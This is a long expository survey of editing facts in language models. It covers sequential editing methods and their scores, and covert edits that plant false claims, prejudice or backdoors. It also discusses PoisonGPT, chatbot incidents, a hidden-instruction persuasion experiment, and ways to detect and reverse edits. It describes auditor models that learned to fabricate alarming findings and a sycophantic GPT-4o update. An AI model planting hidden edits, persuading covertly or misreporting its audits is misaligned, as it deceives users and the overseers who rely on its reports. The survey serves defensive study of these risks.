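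SCR had the best average in every comparison with weight editing on zsRE, but not the best score on every measure. After a single edit to Qwen3-14B, ROME's reliability was 68.5% and SCR's was 49.3%. Retrieval also makes every answer slower, because the system has to search the store and the model has to read a longer prompt. Someone who publishes an open-weight model can't make users install the fact store. The results still favour retrieval for an operator who controls the whole system and wants current facts.

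### Editors built for long sequences

Newer methods aim specifically at long sequences, and some of the results look very different. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, also presented at ICML, study three of them, UltraEdit, RLEdit and their own StableEdit. All three use *lifelong normalisation*. For each edit, the program takes the gradient $v$ at the output of the layer, which points to the change the edit needs, and rescales it using statistics from all the edits so far:

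$$\tilde v = \frac{v - m}{\sigma}$$

Here $m$ is the running mean and $\sigma$ the running standard deviation of each component. The program then calculates the weight change from $\tilde v$ by a regression that penalises large updates. Subtracting $m$ removes what all the edits have in common, so later updates overlap less with earlier ones. The estimates of $m$ and $\sigma$ improve as edits accumulate, and starting them at the first edit gave better results on later edits than starting them halfway through the sequence. StableEdit adds a warm-up with a few practice edits and corrects for correlations between components.

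This is compatible with Ren and colleagues' theory, in which distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits only if the edits push in the same direction, because normalisation removes that shared push.

Ma and colleagues made 17,000 to 20,000 edits, 100 at a time, to models with six to eight billion weights, and extended some runs to 500,000 and 2 million edits. On the zsRE dataset, StableEdit scored 90.6% on edited questions and 88.4% on paraphrases with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It scored 72.4% and 66.9% after 500,000 edits on the WikiBigEdit dataset. Scores on five standard language tests stayed close to the original model's through 30,000 edits, while scores with older methods fell sharply.

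The scores are probably inflated. The unedited model got 36.8% on the zsRE questions, whereas a closely related model got 2.7% when Ren and colleagues tested it with free generation. Such a high starting point suggests token-by-token scoring, in which familiar phrases raise the score. Specificity also rose, from 38.9% before editing to 48.2%, so it can't be a measure of unchanged behaviour. The language tests mostly involve choosing between a few labels, so they are weak evidence about long answers or mathematics. The stability may well be real, but the 90.6% isn't comparable with AlphaEdit's 69.5% in the table above.

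Two other papers also report methods that still work after about 20,000 edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) made about 19,000 edits on one dataset and 21,000 on another, one fact at a time, and reports better results than UltraEdit and RLEdit on most measures. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts, and shows sample answers from Llama-3-8B that are still correct and fluent after 20,000 edits. Individual samples are weaker evidence than scores, but they reveal repetition and rambling that token matching misses.

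Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, tested their method, GLIME, under both teacher forcing and free generation. GLIME trains on each new fact together with a few earlier edits, blocks changes along directions that earlier edits used, and adds unrelated pairs of good and bad answers so that the model keeps writing well. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MQuAKE, GLIME's reliability was 94% under teacher forcing and 83% in free generation, while AlphaEdit's was 91% and 60%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's reliability fell from 99% under teacher forcing to 20% in free generation.

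GLIME stayed fairly stable up to 5,000 edits, whereas AlphaEdit declined sharply after about 3,000. General abilities mostly held, although the score for following instructions fell from 53% to 49%. But the edited Llama model answered only 18% of the questions that required several steps of reasoning. The newer methods have made much more progress on preventing collapse than on getting models to use the edited information.

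### Checks before using an edited model

Each of these checks would catch a failure described above.

1. **Let the model write and stop by itself**, with the instructions that real users' prompts will contain. Under these conditions, success fell from about 96% to 38.5%.
2. **Negate the edited fact, and ask whether it is true.** Many edited models gave the new answer after "is not" and rejected the same fact as false.
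3. **Ask questions that need the fact as one step**, and read the reasoning as well as the answer. A reasoning model can talk itself out of an edit.
4. **Compare the edited model with the original on the same prompts**, including close neighbours of the edit. Reference answers can't show what changed if the original model didn't give them either. After an edit against one bias, the prompts should cover other groups too, since bias can spill over.
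5. **Make all the planned edits before testing general skills.** MEMIT looked healthy at 500 edits and scored zero at 1,000.
6. **Test the oldest edits again at the end**, because later batches can overwrite them.
7. **Give the unedited model the same facts in its prompt.** If that works better and the operator can accept slower answers, there may be no need to edit the weights.

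## Covert edits and their possible influence

A *covert edit* is an edit that its maker hides from the people who use or rely on the model. Any of the techniques described so far could produce one, since the calculation that corrects an error can also replace a fact with a falsehood.

### Who could make one, and why

| Who | What they can change | Whom it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who republishes an open-weight model | The weights of their own copy | People who download it, and users of anything built on it |
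| An employee of an AI company | The weights or standing instructions of a hosted model | Every user, until a colleague notices |
| An operator | The prompt and whatever surrounds the model | Customers of that product |
| A state | Any of these, if it controls or infiltrates a company | Possibly most users in a country |

Someone who covertly edits a model might plant a false claim about a vaccine, bias its answers on a political question, or make it recommend one firm's products. The censorship in DeepSeek-R1 is a documented case of state influence on a model's weights, though it came from the developer's training rather than a later edit.

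Narrow edits are hard to notice because few prompts reveal them. Suppose an edit changes the answers to a share $p$ of ordinary prompts. A tester who tries $n$ prompts at random meets at least one altered answer with probability

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the probability $p$ that a prompt triggers the altered answer is one in a million, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1% chance of triggering it at least once. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day would give the altered answer about 100 times daily.

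*Stealth edits to large language models* describes an extreme case of covert editing, a small weight change that sets the model's response to a single chosen prompt. Random testing would almost never find such an edit, but the edit would also be nearly useless for misleading the public, because hardly anyone would type that prompt. To reach more people, an edit has to affect more prompts, which gives testers more chances to find it.

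A slant can affect many prompts and still escape notice, as the bias in the hiring experiment did until the researchers compared matching CVs.

### Planting false claims and prejudice

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested harmful edits on five open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights. They used 100 false claims that contradict common sense ("Vaccines contain microchips"), 100 false claims with specialist terms ("Osteoblasts impede myelination") and 127 prejudiced sentences. They compared ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and putting the claim in the prompt, which changes no weights. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer matched the planted claim.

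These are the success rates averaged over the five models. Before editing, no model gave the planted answers more than 12% of the time.

| Method | Type of claim | Original question | Reworded question | Another name for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Common sense | 74% | 49% | 50% |
| | Specialist | 65% | 48% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning | Common sense | 60% | 45% | 49% |
| | Specialist | 51% | 37% | 32% |
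| Claim in the prompt | Common sense | 92% | 77% | 85% |
| | Specialist | 89% | 83% | 53% |

The averages hide large differences between models. ROME planted 90% of the common-sense claims in Llama 3 but only 45% in Alpaca.

The test was also lenient. The models had to answer in a short phrase, and some questions assumed part of the claim. "What does boiled garlic water cure?" makes it hard to answer that it cures nothing. One reworded question asks what people claim vaccines contain, and "microchips" is arguably a correct answer. The scores therefore show that an edited model will often repeat a false claim in response to a leading question, but not that it would bring the claim up or defend it.

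The questions about prejudice described two people and asked which one had some bad quality, without giving enough information to tell. One question mentioned a girl and a boy who had just joined a class and asked for the gender of the one who was poor at mathematics. After ROME had planted the matching sentence, Llama 3 named the targeted group in 92% of the gender questions, up from 44%, and in all the race questions, up from 15%.

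#### Can one sentence make a model prejudiced in general?

Chen and colleagues also planted one prejudiced sentence at a time in the model, then tested it on questions about gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability. With ROME, a single sentence about gender raised Llama 3's bias scores for race, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender. They call the effect on fairness catastrophic.

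The results could have a milder explanation, because the score counts any answer other than "unknown" or its equivalent as biased, whichever group the model names. An edit that taught the model to pick someone instead of answering "unknown" would raise the score in every category, even if its choices favoured no group. That would still be a serious fault in a model that assesses people, but it would differ from spreading prejudice. Planting a harmless sentence in the same format would help to tell the two apart, but the paper includes no such comparison. The effect also depended heavily on which sentence was planted. Across five sentences about gender planted by fine-tuning, the resulting race scores had a standard deviation of 22 points.

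#### Ordinary benchmarks barely change

After a single harmful edit, Llama 3's scores on four general tests changed by no more than 1.3 points. Edits that corrected errors changed them by up to 2.5 points, so a reader couldn't use the scores to tell a malicious edit from a helpful one.

This is expected, because none of the four tests covers the planted claims. Two of them also look insensitive. The unedited model's 62% on BoolQ is about what it would get by always answering "true", and 99.6% on GSM8K is suspiciously high for a model of this size that had to answer without showing its working. The result is good evidence that passing general benchmarks doesn't rule out a planted claim, but weaker evidence that the edits did no other damage.

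### Do planted claims affect reasoning?

In *EditRisk-Bench* (2026), Mao, Lin and colleagues combined existing datasets into a benchmark of nearly 7,000 items, of which 4,868 need two or more steps of reasoning. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after counterfactual edits:

| Method | Gives the planted fact | Reaches the conclusion that follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 21% |
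| MEMIT | 92% | 16% |
| WISE | 100% | 48% |
| IKE (claim in the prompt) | 56% | 30% |

The scores in the last column were already 13% to 16% before editing, so ROME and MEMIT added very little. The unedited model also scored about 25% on planted facts it had never seen, which suggests that the scoring gives credit for partial matches.

Mao and colleagues conclude that malicious editing can reliably cause incorrect reasoning, but their results for ROME and MEMIT suggest that the model repeats the false claim and seldom reasons from it. This agrees with the earlier finding that such edits are shallow. A shallow edit may be enough to mislead someone who asks only one question, though someone who asks several is more likely to run into a contradiction.

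Other methods of covert editing can be more effective than these two weak ones. Training on synthetic documents implants false claims more deeply. Capable models also reason well from false information in their prompts. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 reached the false conclusion about 70% of the time with a method that splits a question into steps and supplies the false facts. When the experimenters supplied the whole set of edits at once, DeepSeek-R1's rate fell to 46%.

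More plausible claims seemed more likely to affect answers that depended on them indirectly. The ROME-edited Llama model answered 46% of multi-step questions when the edits reflected real changes in the world, compared with 21% when the edits were counterfactual. But about three quarters of the questions about real changes needed only two steps, compared with 38% of the others, so part of the difference may come from easier questions.

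As in the 2024 study, general benchmarks changed little, and no score fell by more than 1.3 points after a ROME edit. The figures for prejudiced edits match those of Chen and colleagues to the second decimal place, so they aren't an independent check. ROME did considerable damage close to the edit, though, with a locality of only 42% for Llama 3. A tester would be much more likely to notice something wrong by asking about related subjects than by running a standard benchmark.

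### An unprotected supply chain

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that model editing poses serious risks that the field has largely overlooked. Their case has four parts:

1. Editing tools are free, cheap to run and precise.
2. Researchers have already used them to plant misinformation, prejudice and backdoors, and to weaken safety training. A bank that used a model with a backdoor to assess loans might approve any application containing certain words.
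3. Sites such as Hugging Face, where people share models, let users upload a modified model without verifying how they modified it. A publisher might offer a model that really is better at summarising news, and nobody would check whether that was the only change.
4. Few people expect such tampering. Users who get a false answer will probably put it down to ordinary AI error, and most of the regulations that Youssef and colleagues examine deal with how developers train models. The EU's AI Act is an exception.

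People who never use the model are also at risk. If a journalist writes with an edited model, a planted claim could reach all of the journalist's readers.

Youssef and colleagues answer three objections, including the objection that edits ruin models. They reply that researchers have fixed the worst failures. This is convincing in the case of an attacker who needs only a few edits, since the collapses described earlier mostly followed long series of edits. But they support their claim that edits are precise with ROME's score of 99.8% on GPT-2 XL, and similar success rates fell steeply when researchers let edited models write freely.

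A second objection is that most people use hosted models such as ChatGPT, which outsiders can't edit. Youssef and colleagues respond that journalists and organisations with confidential data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that an employee could alter a hosted one. How much this matters depends on how many people download models from publishers they don't know, and the paper gives no figures for that.

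The third objection is that unedited models already contain errors and prejudice. A deliberate edit, however, can be more targeted and can evade checks that look for broad patterns. The same is true of ordinary fine-tuning, which a dishonest publisher could use instead. The risk comes from unverified uploads, whatever technique produced them, and Youssef and colleagues want verification to cover every kind of update.

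Their argument would be much weaker if it turned out that most people get their models directly from the original developers, or that planted claims rarely survive realistic use. The absence of known attacks is only weak evidence against it, because a successful covert edit might never become known.

### Demonstrations and incidents

The best-known demonstration is *PoisonGPT* (2023), in which Huynh and Hardouin describe how their company, Mithril Security, used ROME to make the open-weight model GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. They published the edited model on Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of EleutherAI, the group that made the original.

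The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of space travel, so this mainly shows that an edit won't be detected by a benchmark on an unrelated subject.

According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. The model's page included a warning that it was for research and didn't come from EleutherAI, but no warning that it contained a false claim. Huynh, the company's chief executive, thought most people who downloaded it knew what it was, and called the consequences minor. The company was advertising a product for certifying where models come from, so it had a commercial interest in raising alarm.

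The documented incidents with deployed chatbots are different in kind:

| Date (2025) | Chatbot | What changed | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Grok | Prompt | An employee acted without asking for confirmation |
| April | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Weights | An update had unintended effects |
| May | Grok | Prompt | Someone made an unauthorised change |
| July | Grok | Prompt | A code update included an outdated instruction |

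In May, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI attributed this to a change in the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14 that bypassed the company's code review. The statement doesn't mention the model's weights. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and monitor its answers around the clock, but it didn't name the person responsible or give technical details.

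Newsday (2025) describes the February case, in which Grok had an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI again blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

The April case did involve the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update on April 25 made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI explaining that it makes such updates by further training. But the company had announced no intention to make the model flatter people, and it described the change as a mistake.

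These cases show that one change can alter a chatbot's answers for a very large audience before the company corrects it, although none of them is a covert weight edit meant to mislead users. They are also a biased sample, because people noticed them only because the behaviour was conspicuous. A prompt that made the chatbot mention South Africa only when someone asked about it would have attracted much less attention.

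A company can also reverse a change to a prompt more easily than a change to weights that people have downloaded. xAI could correct Grok for everyone by replacing the prompt on its own servers. When Hugging Face disabled PoisonGPT, this did not change the copies that people had already downloaded.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

An unnoticed edit does harm only if it changes what people think or do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested for such changes among 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks.

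For the next eight weeks, the chatbot followed a hidden instruction with one group to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Two other groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers changed only the instructions, not the weights.

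| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert effect was small partly because the argument seldom came up. The researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities for it, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it.

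Rarity doesn't explain everything. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those people is

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 \text{ standard deviations}$$

which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is evidently a weak form of persuasion. The covert chatbot's sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 words in the open one. Participants whose earlier chats offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions didn't shift further.

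Timing may exaggerate the contrast. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right afterwards, whereas many people in the covert group had last encountered the argument days or weeks before. In a side experiment about social media, the effect of a more direct conversation fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations within three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at a similar rate, the lasting difference would be less than tenfold, though still large.

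Covert persuasion also had a downside for the chatbot's provider. The covert group used the chatbot about as much as the others, but rated it more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were only 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, so most users probably didn't realise what was happening.

### Planted facts and very large audiences

Velez and colleagues measured opinions about a policy, which people can hold for many reasons. When an edit plants a false fact instead, a user who asks about it may have no opinion to defend. Someone who asks what a medicine does will probably accept a false answer more readily than an unrequested argument about economics. The experiment didn't test this, so its one-point result doesn't estimate how many people would believe a planted fact.

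Reaching people is also a problem for planted facts, because a narrow edit affects only those who ask about its subject. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. In 100 million conversations, 0.01% would still be 10,000 conversations.

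A chatbot edited to favour a product might have more opportunities to recommend it, since users who ask what to buy have already raised the subject. None of these experiments measured the effect of such recommendations.

A small average effect can matter when the audience is large. If opinion moved by one point among 10 million users, about 100,000 would change sides. But the interval around that estimate runs from 160,000 people moving away from the promoted view to 370,000 moving towards it. Velez and colleagues accept that such an effect could matter in a close election, though they expect less movement on polarised issues than on basic income. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary users might encounter a covert argument less often.

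The experiment could also underestimate the effect for other reasons. The instruction was deliberately restrained, participants knew they might encounter persuasive content, and further training can make a model more persuasive than an instruction does. A company that used stronger persuasion would probably shift more opinions, but users and outside auditors would also have more to notice.

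## Finding and undoing edits

An inspector who has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect ones and see every change. Without the originals, the inspector has to look for traces of tampering in the edited weights. A customer of a hosted model can't see any weights, so has to find prompts that the edit affects.

### With the original weights

The quickest check is a *checksum*, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight almost certainly changes the string. If a downloaded model's checksum matches the developer's, the two files are the same. This works only if the user gets the checksum from the real developer. Someone who mistook PoisonGPT's page for EleutherAI's and used a checksum from that page would not have detected the edit, because the checksum would have matched the edited file.

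Checksums don't help with a model that the publisher has openly fine-tuned or compressed, because the string will differ whether or not the file also contains a hidden edit. The inspector then has to compare the weights themselves, which researchers call *model diffing*. Anthropic likens it to the "diff" tools that let programmers review only the changed lines of a program. The difference $\Delta W = W' - W$ depends on the technique, as the formulas in earlier sections imply:

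| Technique | Difference from the original |
|---|---|
| ROME | One matrix, rank one |
| MEMIT | A few neighbouring layers, with a rank no higher than the number of facts |
| Projecting out a direction $d$ | Rank one, usually in many matrices, always with the column $d$ |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | Low rank, usually in many matrices |
| Full fine-tuning | Small changes to nearly every weight |

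With ROME, the difference $\Delta W$ also contains a clue to the edited subject. Its row vector responds most strongly to the edited key, so an inspector could run the model on a long list of names and see which ones $\Delta W$ affects most. Copying the original matrix back removes the edit completely, but also removes any real improvement the publisher made in the same matrix.

Microsoft researchers showed in November 2026 that changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons can give a model a backdoor. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the company's advice to compare every version of a model with its declared original before deployment and after each update. In such a comparison, an implanted neuron usually shows up as a large change to a few weight vectors, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly.

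That pattern is a good reason to look closer, but it doesn't separate harmful edits from harmless ones. For example, Astra's repair of a looping model changed only 64 columns in each of two layers, while implanting a false claim by training on synthetic documents would produce the broad pattern that looks innocent.

### Reading what fine-tuning taught

When every weight differs slightly, subtracting the original weights from the new ones shows that someone trained the model but reveals little about what it learned. Shone and Dunlap therefore applied the neuron-by-neuron comparison from their unlearning study to models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors, emergent misalignment, or preferences from seemingly unrelated data. The texts that activate a changed neuron, and the words it makes more likely, are clues to what the model learned.

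Fine-tuning reused functions that the neurons already had, which makes the changed neurons easier to interpret. Shone and Dunlap report that the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. These behaviours were planted in research models for study, so it is not yet known how well the comparison works against an editor who tries to evade it.

Activations can also reveal the subject of the training, even on text that has nothing to do with it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a procedure with three steps:

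1. The inspector runs the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random texts and saves the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. For each of the five positions, the inspector subtracts the original's activation from the fine-tuned model's and averages over the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\big)$$

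3. The inspector translates $\bar\delta_j$ into words, by inserting it into a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a token, and also adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model then writes.

One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. The tokens recovered from its activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Another had learned false claims about baking. With the vector added, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced text about a method for baking cakes.

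The researchers then gave this information to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim as an agent that could only chat with the two models, and over 30 times better on specific details. The second ratio is probably so large because the chatting agent rarely found any details. In the baking example, the agent's hypothesis about technical recipes and cooking terms scored 3 out of 5. An inspector with that result would know to look at baking, but would still have to find out which claim about baking is false.

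The traces seem to come from overfitting to training examples that all share a subject. When the researchers removed the average difference from the activations, the fine-tuned model did worse on its training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Slocum and colleagues' method for implanting claims already includes such a mixture for another reason, so a careful editor might hide the traces unintentionally. All 33 models had been fine-tuned, whereas a ROME edit, which mainly affects one subject, would presumably have little effect on the first five tokens of random texts.

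### With only the edited weights

The original may be unavailable, for instance because the publisher hasn't said which model they started from. A strong rank-one edit can still be visible. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one parts,

$$W' = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular to each other and have length one, as do the $v_i$. The *singular value* $\sigma_i$ measures the strength of each part. Training spreads a matrix's strength over many parts, but ROME puts the whole edit into one. If the edit is strong enough to make the new answer beat all the alternatives, it may also be strong enough to become the largest part of the matrix.

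A small example shows how this helps, and how it can fail:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 11 \end{pmatrix}$$

The original matrix had singular values of 2 and 1. The edit added 10 to the smaller one, so they are now 11 and 2. Deleting the largest component removes the edit, along with the original component of size 1 in the same direction. If the edit had added only 0.5, the singular values would be 2 and 1.5, and deleting the largest component would remove original content and leave the edit in place.

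Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tested this on 310 CounterFact edits made one at a time with ROME. They deleted the largest parts of the edited matrix and checked whether the model's next token matched its original answer or the planted one.

| Parts deleted | GPT-2 XL: original / planted | GPT-J: original / planted | Llama 3 8B: original / planted | Qwen2.5-7B: original / planted |
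|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% / 7% | 32% / 61% | 5% / 95% | 32% / 63% |
| 5 | 91% / 2% | 77% / 3% | 67% / 20% | 57% / 34% |
| 15 | 94% / 1% | 79% / 2% | 80% / 6% | 63% / 25% |

In GPT-2 XL, the largest part pointed in nearly the same direction as ROME's update (cosine 0.98). In Llama 3 the cosine was only 0.20, and the next few parts resembled the update more, so deleting one part achieved almost nothing. Removing the planted answer was easier than restoring the original one, as the toy example would suggest. Each deletion also removes some of the original matrix, so anyone who repairs a model this way should test its other knowledge afterwards.

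#### Recovering the planted answer

The same paper also presents EditScope, a method for reading the planted answer from the weights. It starts with edited matrices whose planted answers the inspector knows. EditScope inserts each matrix into the model, feeds in five meaningless tokens, and trains other weights in the same layer until the model outputs the planted answer. After training on 600 such matrices, EditScope recovered the answers from new ones in 88.5% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the edit came from ROME or an improved version of it. For kinds of fact absent from training, the range was 85.5% to 99.7%.

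A recovered answer is only part of an edit. An inspector who recovers "English" has a narrower search, but still doesn't know that somebody changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. Youssef and colleagues have another method for predicting the relation, which in this case is "mother tongue".

The 600 training matrices pose a more awkward problem, because making them requires editing the original matrix. An inspector who has the original could simply subtract it from the suspect matrix to find the edit. Without the original, the inspector would have to add practice edits on top of the suspect one, which is a harder task than the one in the main experiments.

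The inspector also needs to know, or guess, the editing method. The main figures are for single rank-one edits, but Youssef and colleagues report that their approach extends to MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and that reversal also works for batches and sequences of edits. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents differs because it can spread a claim over many matrices, leaving no single part to delete.

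Projecting out a direction leaves the opposite trace. If $W' = W - dd^\top W$, then

$$d^\top W' = d^\top W - (d^\top d)\,d^\top W = 0$$

so the edited matrix has a singular value of zero, and the vector that goes with it is $d$. An inspector should therefore look at the smallest singular values as well as the largest. (Rounding blurs the zero, and an edit of a different strength, such as Astra's, doesn't produce one.)

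### Hidden triggers

Such projections are common. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction behind refusals. Most come from individuals, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Because their weights are expected to differ from the original model's, a dishonest publisher could also add a backdoor without the changes raising suspicion.

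In November 2026 Harabor and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models of up to eight billion weights by steering. They took a direction from a probe that Anthropic had built with six questions to detect models with hidden triggers. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, so a direction that reveals a backdoor evidently does not always control it. No single steering adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models.

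A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so a user might believe a repair had done no harm.

Finding the trigger is therefore the main task. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner to do this. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner can extract some of those examples. A trigger in the prompt also produces unusual patterns in the model's attention and output probabilities, which help the scanner reconstruct the trigger. But an editor who writes a backdoor straight into a few neurons needs no training examples, so the scanner would have none to extract.

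Qin, Hua and colleagues look for a backdoor's trigger by starting from the behaviour it causes. They assume that the inspector already knows this behaviour and that the trigger has a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than being an arbitrary string. Their program learns a steering vector that produces the behaviour without the trigger, then compares the vector with labelled features from a sparse autoencoder. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases, even with both assumptions.

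Other tools make a model's activations easier to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Descriptions that omit something important give poor reconstructions, so training favours informative ones, but it does not directly reward faithfulness. Auditing agents that used these descriptions beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without the model's training data. An inspector might also use the descriptions to look for a covert edit, if some prompt in the investigation activates it.

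Inspectors can also ask an AI agent to examine the weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the most capable agents can identify anomalous edits. Pogorelec quotes Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, as saying that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires the original weights.

### With only the ability to ask questions

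Early researchers on detection trained simple classifiers to tell edited facts from unedited ones. In a position paper, Youssef and colleagues describe classifiers that use a model's output probabilities or its internal activations. Most customers of a hosted model can't access the activations, and some providers don't supply the probabilities either, so users have to rely on the model's answers.

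The classifiers worked fairly well on locate-then-edit methods but less well on MALMEN, a method similar to MEND, especially when the test facts differed from the training facts. Other researchers have extended the approach to distinguish ordinary updates from planted misinformation, bias or offensive content.

A classifier checks only the facts someone gives it, and a covert edit could concern any fact. Checking a long list can also produce many false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of edited facts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If one fact in a list of 10,000 has been edited, the classifier will probably flag it, but the inspector should also expect about 500 false alarms.

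Auditing agents choose each question based on the last answer, so they don't need a list. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other models whose system prompts contained a hidden behaviour. In their first attempts, an auditor rewarded for alarming findings learned to manufacture them, and one rewarded for naming the hidden behaviour learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

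They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and devoted half of the training exercises to avoiding false alarms, including some exercises on models with nothing hidden in them. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised a false alarm. It mostly ran controlled experiments, changing the framing or scenario and comparing the answers. Karvonen and Marks used a similar method to expose hiring bias with matching CVs.

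The skill carried over to models whose hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning, which is closer to a covert edit than a prompt instruction is. However, Rosu and Wang cite AuditBench, a test in which the auditing systems that companies use largely failed against models hardened to resist them. If questioning alone finds nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the model is unedited, particularly if the editor expected an audit.

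Users of a hosted model can't undo an edit to its weights, because only the company hosting it can restore an earlier version. Users can instead put the correct fact in the prompt or change provider.

### Signatures and records

The most useful safeguard is to keep the original weights available and easy to identify, since they make inspection much easier. A developer can *sign* a model by encrypting its checksum with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the file came from the private key's holder. A signature check would have exposed PoisonGPT to users who knew EleutherAI's public key, because the company behind PoisonGPT couldn't have produced EleutherAI's signature.

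A signature identifies who approved a file, but if an attacker edits the model before it is signed, the signature will certify the edited version. Pogorelec notes that an attacker could reach the weights through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so a company's own models are exposed too. Companies therefore also need a record of every change, with the version it started from, the training data and the person who approved it.

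Someone also has to verify those records. Youssef and colleagues want platforms or third parties to confirm that a published model results only from the training its publisher describes. This is difficult because repeating a training run costs money, and small numerical differences between machines can produce slightly different weights. An inspector would have to decide whether a mismatch came from those differences or from an edit.

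Youssef and colleagues also suggest that platforms award a badge to publishers who declare their edits. This would help honest publishers but wouldn't stop a dishonest one from declaring only the harmless changes. They also propose that developers try to build models that lose their general abilities if anyone edits them without a private key, though they acknowledge that this may be difficult. Such models would also have to withstand ordinary fine-tuning, which is why many people download open-weight models.

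Microsoft (2026) recommends combining a secure development pipeline with testing, monitoring after release and procedures for correcting problems quickly, arguing that no single measure removes every risk. For models that act as agents, it also advises limiting permissions, isolating the code they run and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These limits reduce the damage from an undiscovered backdoor, but they don't prevent a chatbot from giving users false answers.

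### Who has to disclose a modification?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, including technical documentation and a public summary of the training data. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

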